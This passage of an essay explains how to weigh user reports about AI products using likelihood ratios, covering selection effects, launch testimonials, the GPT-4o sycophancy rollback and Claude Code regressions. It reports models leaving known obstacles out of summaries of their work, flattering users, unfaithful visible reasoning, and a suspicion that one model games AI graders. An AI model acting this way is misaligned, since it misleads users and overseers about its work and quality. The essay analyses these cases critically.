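Someone who reads one amazing story can't tell the first system from the second, because both were practically certain to produce one, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The ratio between the first system and the third is only 1/0.70, or about 1.4, although the first succeeds a million times as often. The total number of stories would make the systems easy to tell apart, but people see only the few that spread furthest, and 1,200 a week is enough to fill anyone's feed.

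The Riemann proof showed what a system can do at all, but most disagreements about AI products are about how often they work.

Twenty users whose tasks somebody fixed beforehand are much better evidence about that than 1,200 volunteers. Suppose 12 of the 20 succeed, and we want to know whether the system's true success rate is 60% or 30%. Each success is twice as likely if the rate is 60% (0.6/0.3), and each failure is 0.57 times as likely (0.4/0.7), so:

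likelihood ratio = 2^12 × (0.4/0.7)^8 ≈ 47

Someone who initially thought the lower rate was three times as likely as the higher one should now think the higher one is about 16 times as likely as the lower.

The failures matter here as they did for OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, because the same 12 successes can point either way:

| People who tried | Successes | Rate that the result favours |
|---|---|---|
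| 20 | 12 | 60%, by about 47 to 1 |
| 30 | 12 | 30%, by about 6 to 1 |
| 40 | 12 | 30%, by about 1,560 to 1 |

The calculation also assumes that the results are independent. If all 20 users worked for one company and asked for much the same thing, their results might carry little more weight than a single result.

Even a well-measured success rate doesn't by itself show that a system is general. A general system might complete 60% of office tasks of any kind, while a narrower product might complete 60% of the common kinds, which its developer trained it on, and 20% of the unusual kinds. If 20 users each try one common task and 12 succeed, that result is equally likely from either system. If they each try an unusual task, the same 60% success rate favours the general system by 3^12 × (0.4/0.8)^8, or about 2,100 to 1. The second result is evidence of generality only if the tasks really were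 unlike those in the system's training.

### Who posts, and about which tasks

OpenAI's post launching GPT-6 Astra became the company's most liked ever, and Alberto quotes three of the reactions. Few of the people who reacted can have used the model for long, so they were probably responding to OpenAI's own table of scores.

People who complain are unusual too. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a backlash that spring over a decline in Claude, led by some of its most prolific users. Heavy users are more likely to notice a small change, which makes their complaints useful. But they also give a model harder work than most people do, so their failure rate won't be typical.

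A company's records can show the total number of sessions, which users' reports leave out. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, by about 235,000 people, including the dull sessions that nobody would post about. But only the company can carry out such an analysis, and a record of a session may not show whether the work was still good a month later.

Users also choose which tasks to try. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* collects many reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra. One user, Kevin Lacker, gives every problem to OpenAI's cheaper model, Sol, and asks Astra only when Sol fails. If Sol solves 80 of 100 problems and Astra then solves 10 of the remaining 20, he will see Sol succeed 80% of the time and Astra 50%. Yet Astra might have solved 90 of the 100 by itself. Another user has Astra review code but doesn't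 plan to let it build anything, so her praise covers only reviewing.

### What users see of the work

Many users rely on the model's own summary of what it did, which is risky. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. If an agent couldn't open one of five files and doesn't mention it, the user may sincerely report that it handled all five, and the mistake may go unnoticed until somebody needs the fifth.

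Models can also flatter people into giving good reports. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI had started to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its training signals, and it acknowledges that such ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. A person who asks such a model to assess a business plan may come away impressed with both the plan and the model.

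The tendency to credit programs with understanding is much older. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by using simple rules to turn people's statements back into questions. Some users treated it as if it understood them, and people now call this the ELIZA effect. Marcus told the Royal Society that language models are "deeply flawed imitators" that prey on the ELIZA effect, according to R&D World.

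Today's models also display what looks like their thinking. In a Hacker News discussion with Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, several users said they read this text to find out where the model is going wrong. Another user quoted an Anthropic study of models that had used a hint to reach their answers. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek R1's 39%. The text therefore isn't a reliable record of how the model got its answer. It can still be useful, since one user said he often notices from it that he forgot to include an instruction.

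The ELIZA effect is a reason to discount a user's statement that a model "really understands" something, but a much weaker reason to discount a statement that the code it wrote ran, because the user can check that without forming an opinion about the model's mind. The effect also doesn't show that current models lack understanding, since ELIZA would have impressed people whether or not current models understand anything.

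### Launch testimonials and unnoticed changes

Companies choose the testimonials in their launch announcements. Suppose 1,000 people test a model before release. If 60% of them love it, the company has 600 favourable quotes to choose from, and if only 2% love it, there are still 20. The company can print the five best in either case, so they are very weak evidence of how many testers loved the model. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that many of its employees use Sol as their default model. That is probably true, but employees may have reasons other than quality to use their own company's model.

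An admission deserves more weight, because a company has less reason to publish one if it isn't true. When the same models came out, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had more work to do on making them "nice to work with". He added that their intelligence was extraordinary, but one would expect him to say that whether or not it was true.

Two people who name the same product may also have used different systems. By May 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, all under the same name. It didn't announce the update that made the model more flattering in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. One user in the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* asked for a simple change log and the option to decline an update.

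The software around a model can change too, as it did several times during the revolt that Nolan describes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the spring of 2026:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to freeze.
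- On 26 March, it introduced a bug. If a user left a session idle for over an hour, the program was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but it went on clearing it at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its messages short. A broader set of tests later showed that this lowered performance by 3% on one evaluation.

Cherny said the program had shown users a pop-up about the first change. One user replied that he learned of it only when the quality "nosedived", and that he lost about a day's work as a result. So even a careful user who compared Claude in February with Claude in April was partly comparing different settings.

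### Viral failures

Sceptics' anecdotes, like enthusiasts', don't show how reliable a system is. If 1.2 billion people each made one request a week, a system that answered 99.9% of them correctly would still make 1.2 million mistakes a week. Marcus mentions wiring diagrams "that might actually kill people" who trusted them. One such diagram is reason enough for an electrician to check every diagram, but it doesn't show how often models get them wrong.

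The failures that readers see are also selected. Somebody may have tried 30 trick questions and posted the one the model got wrong, or used a free model at its lowest setting, or left out that the model answered correctly on the next attempt. The developer may have fixed the fault by the time the screenshot spreads.

A failure is much better evidence when other people can repeat it. If 18 of 20 people send the same simple question to the same model at the same setting and get the same wrong answer, bad luck is a poor explanation. That result would be evidence against a claim that the model matches people at that kind of task, but weaker evidence against a claim that the model is AGI, because most definitions of AGI allow a few gaps.

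Details can also rule out a possible cause. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained during the Claude Code revolt that the agent was sloppy and repeated its mistakes even though he had set its effort to maximum, so the lower default effort setting couldn't explain his trouble. His description resembles the effects of the memory bug, though his post alone can't show that the bug was the cause.

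### When users and testers were right

OpenAI had warning of the trouble with its GPT-4o update. Before the release, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it relied on these favourable results and released the update. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout, and has since called the launch "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

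The A/B test was itself a tally of users' reactions, so this case compares two kinds of user report and doesn't show that expert impressions are better than metrics. The testers were experienced model designers who knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave, while the users in the A/B test only judged whether they liked the answers. OpenAI doesn't disclose how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they felt slightly uneasy about every update, their unease about this one would have had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it was no evidence of a problem.

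Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar case later that year, in which three faults made some of Claude's answers worse between August and early September. One sent requests to the wrong servers. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third, in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips, sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It didn't open an investigation until late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

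An average can miss a problem that some users find obvious. The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose it cut the success rate on those requests from 80% to 40%. The overall rate would drop by 0.32 points, which is too little to notice on a noisy benchmark. But a user whose request reached a wrong server was likely to be sent back to it with each follow-up, so that person's success rate might have halved for a whole session. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to a wrong server, while the others had no trouble from this fault and couldn't see why people were complaining.

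Anthropic's evaluations also missed the problem because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company says the most helpful reports described specific changes, gave examples of odd behaviour or showed patterns across different uses.

In both cases, users or testers noticed a change that metrics had missed, but they were less successful at explaining it. During the 2026 revolt, many people suspected that Anthropic was deliberately weakening Claude because the company was short of computing power. Anthropic denies ever doing this, and also denied it in 2025. It would have reason to deny it even if it were true, but specific, dated bugs are a better explanation than a general suspicion, especially since the product improved when Anthropic fixed them.

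### High scores and unhappy users

GPT-6.2 Astra has produced a similar conflict, so far unresolved. The model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter harness and 70.3% with the standard one. It got 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, where the previous record was 20%. Yet Mowshowitz found that most users' feedback was negative. He thinks the model has very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. He wrote in a later post on thezvi that he still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5.

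The harshest review he quotes comes from the media company Every, which gets models before release and tries them on its real work. Nobody on its 30-person team who tried Astra 6.2 switched back to it. They thought it wrote worse than before and stopped too early when building software. But several people working on mathematics were delighted, and one said it finished a project he had spent two months on with Opus 5.5. Others get good results by having Claude give Astra narrowly defined jobs, so they don't have to deal with it themselves.

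These reports are more consistent with the scores than they first appear. Benchmarks and mathematical conjectures state the task, but someone who asks for "a better version of this page" leaves the model to work out what would make it better. A model could easily improve at clearly stated tasks while getting worse at vague ones. Mowshowitz suspects something more troubling, that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If he is right, this could both raise its scores and annoy its users.

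His evidence is limited because he collected reactions instead of drawing a sample, and many of the people he quotes already used Claude and compared Astra with it. Someone who has learned to get good work out of one model may do badly with another for a few weeks. The reports also conflict on particular points. One user finds Astra much better than Claude at writing clearly, while another, who uses it for mathematics, found it nearly unusable until an update made it good.

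Even so, the complaints deserve some weight, because several people describe much the same fault, Mowshowitz also includes the praise, and Altman conceded part of the criticism. The complaints make it more likely that Astra is harder to use on loosely defined work, but they can't show how much harder. A tester could measure that by giving Astra and Opus 5.5 the same vague requests, hiding the models' names, and asking people to judge the finished work a week later.

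### What makes a report worth more

Users are good at finding failures that nobody thought to test for, because together they try far more things than any evaluation team. They also find new uses. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o episode was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. People who use a system every day can also notice when it changes. Users are much less able to estimate how often a system succeeds, identify why it changed or judge how general its abilities are. METR's first trial with programmers suggests that users may even be wrong about whether a system saves them time.

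A few details can give a reader a rough idea of how much weight a report should carry. The table lists these details for two reports from the spring of 2026. One is an analysis of Claude Code's decline posted by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. The other is Greg Brockman's story, told in an interview, about a physicist who gave OpenAI's model a problem and had a solution 12 hours later.

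| Detail | Laurenzo's report | Brockman's story |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the experience | Laurenzo and her team | An unnamed physicist |
| System and dates | Claude Code, from February 2026 | "Our model", "recently" |
| Task | The team's own engineering work | An unspecified problem |
| Number of attempts | Over 6,800 sessions | One; any failures unknown |
| Comparison | The same team's earlier sessions | None |
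| How somebody checked the result | Counts from session logs | Not stated |
| Reporter's interest | A customer who wants the tool to work | President of the company selling the model |

Laurenzo's report is strong evidence that Claude Code had changed. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* gives some of her figures, which cover nearly 235,000 tool calls. In her logs, cases in which Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. Claude also began editing files after reading less of the surrounding code. If her team was already counting such cases in February, and its work hadn't changed much, this pattern would be unlikely without a change in the product. Anthropic later confirmed that it had changed the product on 4 March.

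Her explanation for the decline, a large drop in how much Claude was thinking, is weaker. Cherny replied that since February the program had hidden the model's reasoning from users, so logs stored on their computers might lack it even when the model had thought as much as before. He acknowledged that Anthropic had also changed how the model decides how long to think and lowered the default effort, so she may have been partly right. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Issue* quotes a passage saying that Claude wrote the report from its session logs, and an agent that finds no reasoning in a log could easily conclude that there hadn't been any. Willison (2026) concludes from Anthropic's account that the complaints reflected real problems in the harness, not in the models.

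Her report is therefore strong evidence that the product got worse, but much weaker evidence about why. It has almost no bearing on whether Claude is a step toward AGI, since any system can get worse when someone changes its settings.

Brockman's story has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for nearly every question. He told it while promoting OpenAI's next model, and could have told it whether the current one solved a tenth of physicists' problems or one in a million. He said the physicist felt that the model "was thinking", an impression that the ELIZA effect makes unreliable. The physicist also thought humanity might never have solved the problem, but nobody can test that now. The story may well be true. If OpenAI published the problem and the solution, other physicists could check the solution. If the physicist disclosed how many other problems he had tried, they could begin to estimate how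 often the model would succeed again.
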